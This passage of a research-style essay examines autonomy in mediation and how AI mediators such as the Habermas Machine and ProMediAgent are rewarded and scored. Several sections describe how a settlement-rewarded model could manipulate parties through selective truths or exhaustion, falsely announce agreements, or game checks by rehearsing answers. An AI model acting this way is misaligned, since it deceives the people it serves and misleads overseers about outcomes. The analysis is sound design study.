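A mediator who had read the bank record could work out the right terms and talk Ana and Ben into signing them. People who put autonomy first would object even if the terms were perfect, because the decision belongs to the partners.

Consent also justifies a mediated settlement, as evidence and appeals justify a court's judgment. Nobody in a mediation rules on the facts, so a settlement binds Ben only because he agreed to it. *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (Welsh, 2001) cites Carrie Menkel-Meadow's argument that a settlement without real consent lacks one of the main reasons for enforcing it.

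### Three tests

Whether a party acted autonomously comes down to three questions:

- **Freedom to enter and leave.** Could each party refuse to mediate, or stop, without paying a price for it?
- **Understanding.** Did each party know the important facts, the terms and the walk-away alternative?
- **Authorship.** Did the parties come up with the terms, or at least shape them?

Suppose the mediator tells Ana and Ben that a court could go either way, suggests $6,000 and reminds them that they can stop at any time. They sign. The settlement passes the first test because either partner could have left. It fails the second because neither has seen the bank record, and Ben thinks he is paying to avoid a case he has an even chance of losing. It fails the third because the mediator chose the figure and did so by taking the midpoint.

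Other combinations are possible. Ana could write every word of a deal she doesn't understand. Many courts order people to try mediation, and someone sent there by a court could still write a good agreement. Hedeen (2005), in *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, argues that such people must still be free to leave at any point, with or without a settlement, and adds that in practice they are not always free to do so.

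### What the professional standards require

The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators define self-determination, the mediators' term for autonomy, as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". These choices include who mediates, how the process runs and whether to stay. A mediator must not undermine self-determination to raise settlement rates or fees, or because court staff want cases closed. Under the standards, a mediator cannot guarantee that a choice is informed but should, where appropriate, tell parties why it is important to consult other professionals.

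The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) go further and treat informed decision-making as a separate duty. Mediators must encourage the parties to generate options, tell them they can reject any proposal, including the mediator's own, and never pressure them to settle. Mediators should also offer the parties time to reflect before anyone signs.

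Choices about the process are easy to overlook. Reilly (2023) points out in *The Unfulfilled Promise of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that people in court programs do not consistently get a say even in whether to meet in person or online. Whether to have an AI mediator at all is a larger choice about the process. Under the AFCC standards, a mediator should get the parties' informed consent before using technology, which includes AI, and should tell them about the alternatives.

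### How the courts narrowed the idea

Welsh describes a fuller ideal of self-determination that inspired many mediators in the 1970s and early 1980s. The parties would take part directly in the discussion, choose the standards for judging a solution, create the options and make the final decision. As courts adopted mediation, lawyers took over most of the first three tasks. The parties increasingly chose among options that others offered, and their self-determination shrank to the power to accept or reject a settlement.

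Even that power can be fragile. In 1995, a police officer in Bellaire, Texas, shot and killed the 17-year-old son of Noel and Rebecca Allen. The Allens sued the city and the officers. Three years later they spent a Saturday in mediation, from 10:30 a.m. until about 6:45 p.m. Their lawyer said the mediator told them perhaps 40 times that they had "zero chance" and that the case would destroy their family. They agreed to an offer, changed their minds when they saw it in writing, and signed after another hour and a half of argument. At about 11 that night they phoned their lawyer to withdraw from the settlement.

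The federal judge wrote that bullying by a mediator was unacceptable, but he criticized the Allens more strongly, accusing them of a "frontal attack on the mediation process itself". He never ruled on whether the settlement bound them. A state court later enforced it, though the Allens had not argued coercion there. In another case Welsh describes, a woman said that her mediation ran from 9 a.m. to 1 a.m., that she was hungry and in considerable pain, and that she had not read or understood the agreement. The court held that even if all this were true, it would not amount to excessive pressure.

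Welsh doubts that better definitions would help much. She proposes a compulsory three-day cooling-off period in which either side could withdraw, like the one American consumers get after buying from a door-to-door salesman. This would also give mediators a reason not to bully people into signing, since the settlement could be lost within days. She expects critics to object that parties will back out from remorse. But Florida already gave some families ten days to withdraw, and the anecdotal evidence she gathered suggests that very few did.

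A developer could copy this by rewarding only agreements that last three days. Suppose all eight runs of the bakery dispute end with a signed agreement, and the model presses the partners hard in four of them. If the partners withdraw from three of those four agreements and keep the rest, the pressed runs get an average reward of 0.25 and the others get 1, so training discourages pressure. But if nobody looks at the bank statement during the three days, the uninformed $6,000 deal will last too.

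Nolan-Haley (1999), in *Informed Consent in Mediation*, concentrates on that second problem. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands an operation and its alternatives before agreeing to it. She argues that a mediator's duties under this principle depend on where the mediation takes place, how voluntary it is and whether the parties have lawyers. Ana and Ben have no lawyers, so their mediator should do more to make sure each of them is informed.

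Full self-determination may be unattainable, as Lande argues in the blog post *Are You in Favor of Self-Determination in Mediation?*. Lande admires the ideal but would rather promote "the best possible decision-making under the circumstances". This is sensible advice for a person, but a developer still has to decide what quality of decision-making is good enough.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

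Mediators cannot impose anything on the parties, so they steer with persuasion and trust, as Garcia Ayala and colleagues found in their interviews. Some persuasion must be compatible with the parties' autonomy, because otherwise mediators could not say anything without violating it.

Persuasion can usefully be defined as giving people reasons they can examine and reject, and manipulation as getting around their judgment, for example by exploiting tiredness or creating a false impression. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the method would still work if the mediator explained it. Telling a party that they need proof because a judge will ask for it works just as well when the mediator is open about it, but keeping them in the session until they are too tired to argue works much less well if the mediator tells them that is the plan.

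The Allens' mediator testified that he knew of no similar shooting case in which the appeals court had upheld a win for the plaintiff, and that he had a duty to point out the risk. He may have been right about the law. If so, the Allens needed to hear it once, but they learned nothing new from the fortieth repetition.

Selective truth is harder to classify. Suppose that in the caucuses the mediator tells Ana only about the weaknesses in her case and Ben only about the weaknesses in his. Ana lowers her estimate of her chances from 60 to 45 percent, and Ben raises his estimate of her chances from 40 to 55 percent. She will now accept anything above $3,900 and he will pay anything below $8,100, so the settlement zone has grown from $600 to $4,200. Both partners now expect to lose in court, so at least one of them is misjudging the odds. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to knowingly misrepresent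 an important fact, but everything this mediator said was true.

Mediators know about the problem. The EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation*, a reading list for an ethics colloquium run by a federal court in New York and Columbia Law School, includes James Coben's article "Mediation's Dirty Little Secret". An AI mediator could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for settlements could learn from thousands of simulated disputes which true remarks weaken which kind of person.

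### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people at persuasion in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner, and then rated the proposal again. The partner was either a person or an AI system arguing for the proposal. In the control group, the partner was an AI system chatting about a nonpolitical topic. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

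| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

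The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

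The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners thought the partner had made things up.

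Unlike someone chatting about public policy, Ana has $12,000 of her own at stake, which gives her a strong reason to resist persuasion. Ben can also contradict whatever the mediator says in front of him. But he is absent from her caucus, and she may be less guarded with a mediator she believes is neutral.

The persuasion also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about opinions but much less so about settlements, because Ben would still owe the $6,000 after the effect had worn off. No one measured the effect at three days, so it is unclear whether Welsh's cooling-off period would be long enough.

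Developers could limit an AI mediator to short, slow messages, especially when it is discussing whether to accept an offer. But it would then convey less information, and the parties may need some of what it leaves out.

### A goal or a limit

A developer can try to raise settlement rates, joint gain and fairness ratings. Autonomy is poorly suited to this approach, because once Ana can leave whenever she likes without losing anything, she cannot become any freer to leave.

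Proxies for autonomy tend to become unreliable when a system is trained to maximize them. For example, the system could be rewarded for Ana's answer to "Did you feel in control of the decision?", which is close to what Bush and Folger mean by empowerment. The easiest way to improve her answer may be to keep telling her how clearly she is thinking. People can also feel more in control without having more control, as did the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment who could comment on their work target only after the experimenter had set it.

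Another option is to reward refusals, on the theory that people can only refuse if they are free to choose. A model could then earn the full reward by proposing terms that nobody would accept. Rewarding the share of terms that the parties propose themselves makes more sense, but it would teach the model not to suggest trading shifts for money, even though that trade is worth $1,500 to the partners.

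Autonomy makes more sense as a limit on some other goal. A developer might reward joint gain, but only in sessions where both partners were free to leave and understood what they were signing. The system would then get no reward for the $6,000 deal until someone had checked with the bank. Human mediators work under a similar limit, the ban on undermining self-determination to raise settlement rates.

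Someone who shares Welsh's fuller ideal could fairly reply that this aims too low. If writing their own terms is good for people, a mediator should help them do more of it. The AFCC standards tell mediators to encourage such authorship. A reasonable compromise is to make freedom and understanding strict conditions and use authorship to break ties between systems.

### Signs a developer could check

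A limit is useful only if someone can tell when a session has broken it. Each of the three tests suggests something to check, but each check has a loophole.

| Question | How to check | How a model could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Who first proposed each term? | Trace the term back through the transcript | Drop hints until Ben says "$6,000" himself |
| Can each party restate the deal and the alternative? | Ask each of them alone, after the session | Rehearse the answers with them beforehand |
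| Did leaving carry a cost? | Look for fees, penalties and the mediator's response when someone wanted to stop | Make leaving feel like a betrayal of the other partner |

The second check needs an accurate account of the facts. Ben could clearly say that he is paying $6,000 to avoid a coin toss and be wrong that the odds are even. In a simulated dispute, the developer can show the simulated Ben his bank record after he signs and ask whether he would sign again. If he says no, his consent depended on not knowing what the record shows.

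Welsh quotes a California court's list of warning signs of pressure, which includes doing business at an odd hour, insisting on finishing at once, dwelling on the dangers of delay, and saying there is no time to consult a lawyer. An LLM judge could look for most of these in a transcript. The odd-hour sign may need some adjustment, because an AI mediator is available at three in the morning, when some of the people using it, such as bakers, are already at work.

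### When the weaker party agrees

A deal can pass every test and still be bad. Suppose instead that Ben never repaid the loan and that Ana's rent is due on Friday. She offers to drop the whole claim for $2,000 in cash. She is free to leave, she knows that she could expect $5,700 from a lawsuit, and the offer is her own idea. She gives up $3,700 because she is short of money, and she probably will be in the next dispute too. Critics of autonomy say that a mediator who respects such choices helps keep the weaker party at a disadvantage.

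One reply is that Ana knows better than the mediator how much paying Friday's rent matters to her. If a model decided that she was the weaker party and quietly steered Ben toward a higher figure, it would be manipulating him and treating her as incompetent. A better reply is that the mediator can respect her judgment and still try to improve her options. It could ask whether Ben would pay $2,000 now as an advance and leave the rest of the claim for next month. If he agrees, Ana can pay the rent and bargain without a deadline.

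But Ben may refuse, and mediators cannot fix every inequality. *Do You Believe in Magic?* (Welsh, 2017) suggests online tools that give people information and time to reflect before they mediate, and perhaps further duties on mediators to prevent coercion and unconscionable unfairness. Under the AFCC standards, a mediator may pause or end a session if only one side has a lawyer present and the imbalance is too great.

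The objection is strongest where there is abuse. A frightened person may say what is expected of her in front of the person she fears, and the transcript would pass all three tests. The AFCC standards therefore require mediators to screen each party for abuse separately and in confidence, before seeking consent to mediate and throughout the process.

The same standards allow a mediator to stop if the parties are about to sign an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes is unconscionable or unsafe. Stopping overrides the parties' choice of mediator and process, but it does so openly. Unless a court has to approve the terms, Ana and Ben can still make the deal without the mediator.

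## What present AI mediators are rewarded and scored for

Researchers who build AI mediators have mostly aimed at one or two goals, usually some form of agreement. They use some measures to train the system and others only to test it afterwards.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system does not settle disputes like Ana and Ben's. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups find common ground on public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe it, a session takes about 15 minutes:

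1. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate.
4. The system turns the predictions into a ranking for each person and holds a simulated election.
5. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner.
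6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose the bakery's five employees discuss opening on Sundays, and the candidates are "open every Sunday", "open on summer Sundays with volunteers" and "stay closed". The reward model predicts that two employees would rank them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth would put the summer plan first and "open every Sunday" second. The summer plan beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one employee ranks it first. The Schulze method, a voting rule that the system can use, picks any candidate that beats every other candidate head-to-head.

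Other rules for combining preferences would favour other people. Suppose one statement has predicted approval scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another has 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Adding up the scores selects the first statement (37 against 34), while considering only the least satisfied person selects the second. The developers tried both approaches in a predecessor of the system. With scores like these, a person can gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option, a weakness that rankings avoid.

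Every part of this system depends on participants' endorsement. Their rankings trained the reward model, and the statements they rated highly trained the model that writes the candidates. In tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to how much people liked the results.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that the experiments had more than 5,700 participants. A little over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50 percent would be a tie, but the machine took seconds while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided on the issue after the sessions.

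The first round of statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements tended to give minority views more than their share. This may protect people who would be outvoted, but four employees could also end up with a statement that leans toward the fifth's view.

### Volpe's objection

Endorsement may be the wrong target even if the system counts it fairly. Zaghouani summarizes a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, which people lack if they cannot contest how others represent their views. Volpe adds that Habermas, the machine's namesake, did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. His theory treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion.

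In the bakery example, Ana and Ben would both endorse the statement "We want the accounts to be clear from now on." It would score well with any reward model, even though it leaves out the only thing they disagree about.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. They write that developers should build principles of fairness into the system and keep checking that it follows them. They think the election helps because it puts the weighing of opinions in one visible place, where designers can change it. This reasonably answers the question of whose views count, but it doesn't address Volpe's question of whether a discussion should aim at a shared statement at all.

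The critique round is a better defence, since participants can object to the draft and vote on its replacement, but they still can't see which of their words shaped which clause. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause to the contributions behind it, then deleting a contribution and regenerating the clause to see whether that contribution made a difference. This is much like rerunning the bakery dispute with a different account from Ana. Participants could also challenge up to three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people in small minorities. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal.

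### ProMediAgent and the reward for progress

ProMediAgent handles actual disputes, and its developers trained it with the kind of loop described in the first section. For *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) took 972 real Chinese cases from 15 published books. Most of the cases were quarrels between neighbours, at work, within families or over land. Language models rewrote each case as a dialogue, with instructions to keep the facts and the outcome.

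At each turn, the system's planner, a small model, picks one of 11 strategies, and a larger language model writes the words. Most of the strategies come from Chinese manuals for mediators. One of them, "strategic ambiguity", blurs minor issues to protect people's dignity. In the example, the mediator says there is "no need to dwell on who's right or wrong". That could be kind advice for a young couple, but a mediator who used it on the $12,000 loan would never check with the bank.

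The planner first learns to imitate the strategies in the rewritten cases. It then practises on simulated parties, which are language models given an identity, a situation and a claim. After the mediator speaks, another language model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the situation has worsened, stayed the same, improved or been explicitly resolved. The developers convert the answers into numbers and average several of them to get the reward. If "improved" were worth 0.5 and "resolved" 1, four "improved" answers and six "resolved" answers would give a reward of 0.8. A dialogue that reaches 20 turns without a resolution counts as a failure.

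This reward gives the planner credit for progress before anyone agrees, which makes learning easier than a single reward for reaching agreement would. But it counts only progress toward resolution, and the judge does not have to assess whether the terms are fair, lawful or based on the facts.

| ProMediAgent | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 76.9% | 90.7% |
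| Average number of turns | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Change in the parties' behaviour | 0.967 | 0.989 |

The last row is a measure that Wei and colleagues added because two mediations can both succeed and still affect the parties very differently. They cite Bush and Folger for the idea that mediators mainly work on changing how the parties behave. A language model assigns each party's remarks to one of four states:

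- **State 1:** denies any responsibility or problem.
- **State 2:** admits some of the facts but refuses full responsibility.
- **State 3:** accepts mediation and argues over details.
- **State 4:** explicitly accepts the resolution.

The behaviour score is the average number of states by which the parties move up. Reinforcement learning raised the resolution rate by almost 14 percentage points but the behaviour score by only 2 percent. An untrained model with a more elaborate prompting method had a higher behaviour score (1.086) but resolved only 77 percent of cases. Wei and colleagues explain that their reward contains no explicit signal about behaviour.

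The measure has little to do with what Bush and Folger meant, though. Its top state is acceptance of a settlement, and it doesn't track whether a party has become clearer about what they want or more open to the other person. It can also score a mediation lower when the truth comes out than when a party gives in to pressure. Ben starts in state 1 because he says he owes nothing. If the mediator wears him down until he agrees to pay $6,000, he moves up three states, the largest possible improvement, but if he holds firm and Ana finds the bank record, his score may not change at all.

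The measure does catch one kind of failure, which Wei and colleagues call a "short-cut resolution". In one simulated case, Mr Li's cat bit Mrs Qiu while she was walking her dog. ProMediAgent took 14 turns, and both parties accepted that Mr Li would pay part of her medical costs. ChatGPT took 12 turns, but it announced that both had agreed to compromise while Mr Li was still offering only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu still wanted her costs covered fairly. The judge gave both dialogues the full reward of 1, but the behaviour score was 3 for ProMediAgent and 1.5 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had not trained on this reward, so it had not learned to exploit it. A system that did train on it could learn to announce agreements the parties had not reached, because doing so can earn the full reward.

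### When success and satisfaction part company

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* uses a simulator called AgentMediation to study how changes in a dispute affect the outcome, not to train a model. The simulator's developers ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. A mediation succeeds if every simulated party accepts the final terms. The parties also choose one of five satisfaction levels, which the developers convert to a score from 0 to 100.

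In one set of runs, the mediator stayed the same and the developers told the parties how to behave.

| Instruction to the parties | Success rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54.8 |
| One party compromises | 95% | 55.7 |
| All parties compromise | 99% | 58.7 |
| All parties accommodate the others | 97% | 53.4 |
| One party competes | 29% | 43.2 |
| All parties compete | 11% | 35.0 |

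When one party compromises, the success rate rises by 13 percentage points and satisfaction by about one point. Some of this gap arises because the success rate counts only whether a party accepts. If Ben goes from just short of accepting an offer to just willing to accept it, his result changes from failure to success, although he feels almost the same about the deal. The row for accommodating parties is more worrying because the two measures move in opposite directions. The developers call this surface-level consensus, meaning that people agree outwardly while giving up what they wanted. A reward for acceptance would train a mediator to encourage this behaviour.

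The satisfaction figures warrant some caution because they come from language models playing people, and even the legal experts described earlier barely agreed when rating satisfaction. Still, the comparison with competing parties suggests the scale can detect large differences.

The simulator also compares the legal provisions the mediator cites with a list from human experts. The standard mediator found about 30 percent of them without a search tool and 36 percent with one. Yet 82 percent of its mediations without the tool succeeded, so the simulated parties evidently often signed even though the mediator had not cited most of the relevant law.

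### Real sellers and an artificial buyer

Real people are harder to please than simulated ones, and much harder to recruit. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who believes the seller sent the wrong jersey for a sick nephew. The two have posted bad reviews of each other and argue over a refund, the reviews and apologies. Either can walk away.

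The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5, a small one that decided when to step in and a larger one that wrote the message. It wasn't trained for the task, only instructed to stay neutral and guide the parties toward a voluntary agreement. The human mediators were crowd workers, who didn't need any experience. They earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, and a larger one if the deal captured more of the possible joint value, terms that a professional who followed the Model Standards would have had to refuse.

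| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences in walk-aways are small enough to be due to chance. The AI mediator did seem to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in their messages averaged 0.24 before the AI intervened and 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators had no significant effect. These scores come from a language model too. They agreed moderately with human ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) and not at all for fear (0.03).

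The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. When the two sides had different priorities, and so more to trade, disputes with the AI mediator tended to produce more joint points, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which parties to a real dispute don't have to disclose.

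The points themselves are flawed because the experimenters gave both sides zero for a walk-away. This matched the participants' bonuses, but in the story a seller who walks away keeps the money, and their review of the buyer stays up. The average seller gave 39 of 100 points to refusing the refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own review up and 15 to an apology. Walking away would therefore be worth 39 + 16 = 55 points to that seller, while a deal with a full refund and both reviews removed would be worth only 30. The experiment would score that deal as a gain of 30 for the seller, when it is a loss of 25 compared with walking away.

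An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Hale, Kim and colleagues' *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, reports two studies based on people's own judgments. In the first, 106 observers saw one intervention by a language model and one by a human novice in the same recorded quarrel. They preferred the model's by 71 to 35, but none of them was a party to the quarrel. In the second, human novices mediated 98 disputes between people, and the parties rated the outcome, the fairness of the process and the relationship. Ratings were better when the mediator behaved more as a language model would have. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since no AI system mediated any of those disputes.

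### Consensus and changes of attitude

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built *SoCRATES*, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing systems. They had language models find real public disputes in eight fields, from healthcare to international relations, and rewrite them as scenarios. They kept 40 scenarios in which simulated parties failed three times in a row to agree without help. They then varied the parties' number, tactics, tempers and cultures, and the length of the background history.

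An LLM judge rates agreement on each topic, and the researchers average these ratings into a consensus score between 0 and 1. The main result is the consensus gain:

(score with a mediator − score without one) / (1 − score without one) × 100.

If Ana and Ben reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 0.2 / 0.6 × 100, or about 33. The best of eight models averaged 34.4. Most of the eight were small or have since been overtaken, so the score doesn't show what the strongest current models can do. The benchmark also measures how promptly a mediator responds when agreement falls, and the two models that responded fastest were among the worst at raising consensus. This finding may stay relevant for longer than the score.

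The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with expert ratings of agreement, so SoCRATES probably measures agreement well. But it would give the same score for persuading Ben to pay as for persuading Ana to drop the claim. Yun and colleagues recognize that satisfaction, fair procedure, restored trust and emotional repair also matter, but leave them for future work because they are harder to score reliably.

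Judges can also score too generously to tell mediators apart. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had 12 models respond to flame wars on Reddit and used an LLM judge to score the responses out of 10. The averages ranged from 7.8 to 8.4, and a very small model was only 0.6 points behind the best.

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure a change in attitude instead of agreement. It presents 1,661 generated dialogues between simulated people from different countries. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. A language model places the person the mediator addresses on a six-stage scale, from denying that cultural differences exist to combining several cultural perspectives.

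One score averages that person's progress over the rest of the conversation. Someone who moves up two stages immediately and stays there scores 2, while someone who makes the same move halfway through scores about 1. A second score measures how far the judge's estimate shifts in total, including shifts too small to change the stage. Lee and colleagues kept a training example only if its intervention beat an unguided one on both scores, so a model trained on the collection learns from examples selected for attitude change.

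This measure is closer to the transformative idea than ProMediAgent's behaviour score, because a person can advance without agreeing to anything. But it is open to an old complaint about the first edition of *The Promise of Mediation*, that the mediator has decided in advance how people should grow. It also tracks only one of the two speakers, so a mediator could score well by making Ryan more understanding even if Mia didn't change.

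### GUIDE and feeling heard

GUIDE comes closest to scoring how a conversation feels to the people in it. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three as they had an open discussion, negotiated over real money and tried to agree on a charity to support. None of these tasks was a dispute with a history.

The system learns by writing a playbook of rules for when to speak and what to say, without changing the language model itself. It bases the rules on 432 earlier conversations and the participants' comments on them. Whenever it revises the playbook, an LLM judge compares what the old and new versions would do at the same moments. The system keeps rules that help and drops those that consistently do harm. The final playbook has 53 rules, many about staying quiet while the group is making progress.

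Liu and colleagues then tested the playbook on 154 new groups and compared the results with those of the earlier groups, whose AI facilitator had followed prompts written by the researchers.

| Measure | Researchers' prompts | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| Comfortable speaking (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
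| Agreed on a valid split of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |

The fall in friction is the clearest result. The small rise in feeling heard could easily be due to chance, and so could the drops in agreement, although a fall of nearly eight percentage points would matter if it were real. Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign groups to the two facilitators, and the second set of participants already expected less from AI. They also did not compare the AI facilitators with human ones or with groups that had no facilitator. Even so, the study is rare in measuring both how well group members got along and whether they agreed, and the two may have moved in opposite directions.

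### Which goals people have tested

The table separates what shapes each system from what its developers measure afterwards.

| System | What training rewards | What the evaluation measures | Closest goal | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | People's endorsement of a statement | Preference over human mediators, division in the group, weight of minority views | Agreement | Real people |
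| ProMediAgent | An LLM judge's view of progress toward resolution | Cases resolved, turns, change in behaviour | Settlement | Simulated |
| AgentMediation | Nothing | Acceptance, satisfaction, consensus, litigation risk, legal provisions cited | Settlement, satisfaction and legal rights | Simulated |
| Hale and Gratch's mediator | Nothing specific to mediation | Walk-aways, joint points, emotion | Settlement and joint gain | Real sellers, simulated buyer |
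| SoCRATES | Nothing | Consensus gain, timing and effect of interventions | Settlement | Simulated |
| CC-Mediation | Examples selected for attitude change | Timing, size and persistence of attitude change | Better relations | Simulated |
| GUIDE | An LLM judge's preference between interventions | Feeling heard, comfort, friction, agreement | Perceived fairness and relations during the session | Real people |

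Researchers have tested settlement and joint gain on real people, but the participants acted out a quarrel or divided money that the experimenters supplied, and none brought a dispute of their own. Someone who believes a business partner has cheated her may be harder to calm than someone playing a jersey seller in an experiment.

There is less evidence on perceived fairness. GUIDE asked people whether they felt heard, which is only part of perceived fairness. In Hale and colleagues' study, parties rated the fairness of the process, but their mediators were human. On relations between the parties, the evidence from people covers friction during a session and ratings just after it. ProMediAgent and CC-Mediation report larger changes in behaviour and attitude, but only in simulated parties.

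These evaluations include truth and legal rights only in simulation, through AgentMediation's list of legal provisions and a language model's estimate of litigation risk.

None of the measures in the table tests autonomy. Developers often tell their mediators to respect it, as Hale and Gratch did when they asked for a voluntary agreement, but developers do not check whether the parties understood what they were accepting. Hale and Gratch could have begun to check this by asking the seller, after each deal, what they would have kept by walking away.

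## Does agreement lead to better relations later?

If agreements reliably led to better relations, a developer who wanted Ana and Ben to be on good terms next year could reward the model for getting them to sign an agreement today. Few studies have followed people for long enough to test this. The Canadian analysis had almost nothing on long-term effects, and the Postal Service interviews did not compare people who settled with people who didn't. The best evidence comes from courts in Maryland, a community mediation centre in Buffalo, and a trial that followed separated parents for twelve years.

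### Parents in custody disputes

Maryland courts send all contested custody cases to mediation, except where there is abuse. For the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), researchers sat in on 135 of these cases, with 270 participants, and coded what happened using a list of 35 behaviours. They surveyed the parents before and after mediation, phoned them about six months later, and checked the court records a year after the custody decision.

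Some of the mediators' behaviours tended to occur together, and a statistical analysis sorted them into four groups:

- **Reflecting.** The mediator names the feelings and interests behind what a parent has said, and clarifies which topics the parents want to work on.
- **Eliciting.** The mediator asks the parents for solutions, summarizes them, and asks how each might work.
- **Offering perspective.** The mediator gives opinions, suggestions and legal assessments.
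- **Directing.** The mediator sets rules for behaviour, explains one parent to the other, or supports one parent's position.

A mediator could use all four in one session. The researchers estimated which outcomes were associated with greater use of each, after adjusting for the parents' attitudes beforehand, their behavior in the room, whether anyone had ever called the police, and several other differences.

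The more a mediator reflected back what parents said, the less likely the parents were to reach an agreement, but they left more confident that they could work together. Six months later, more reflecting was still associated with larger improvements in how well parents said they could talk about concerns and act as a team, and in their willingness to consider each other's point of view. A model rewarded for signed agreements could therefore learn to reflect less, even though reflecting was the one thing associated with better relations at six months.

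Eliciting made agreement more likely and gave parents the same immediate boost in confidence, but by six months the researchers could no longer detect any benefit. Combining reflecting with eliciting had a positive net effect on agreement, though a weaker one than eliciting alone. The study did not test the combination's effects after six months, but it is reasonable to hope that a mediator who reflects first and then asks for solutions might get both agreements and better relations.

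The six-month findings on reflecting are uncertain. The study tested whether each of four groups of behaviour, and time in caucus, affected seven measures of how the parents were doing, which makes 35 possible effects. Two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce if none were real. Both were for reflecting, which had also improved attitudes right after the session, so they shouldn't be dismissed. But the result for working as a team was only just significant, and it was based on answers from 95 parents. The researchers had reached only 117 of the original 270, and those who had left mediation more confident about working together were more likely to be among them.

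On the day, agreement clearly made parents feel more listened to, less hopeless and more satisfied. Six months later, it had no significant effect on any measure. On the scale for working as a team, each step from no agreement to partial to full agreement went with a rise of 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. The corresponding estimate for reflecting was 0.46, so the data can't rule out a benefit of similar size from agreement.

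Parents who left mediation without an agreement often reached at least a partial one later. Mediation produced no agreement in 40 percent of cases, but only 14 percent ended without at least a partial consent order, which is a court order based on what the parents agreed.

The more time parents spent in caucus, the more likely they were to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides, but they also became more hopeless about the dispute and less confident that they could solve it together. Time in caucus had no detectable effect on whether they reached agreement or on any outcome measured at six months. Caucuses took up only 2 percent of session time on average, and 69 percent at most, so a few unusual sessions may account for much of these results. An AI mediator that talks to each party separately on a phone would be in caucus nearly all the time, which is far outside what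 the researchers observed.

Directing was associated with a lower opinion of the mediator and with more adversarial filings, such as contempt motions and appeals, in the year after the custody decision. The result for filings is especially uncertain because only 23 of 125 cases had one, far too few for a statistical model with 21 variables. Mediators may also have directed more often when parents were fighting harder, and the adjustments may not have fully removed that difference.

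### People in small claims court

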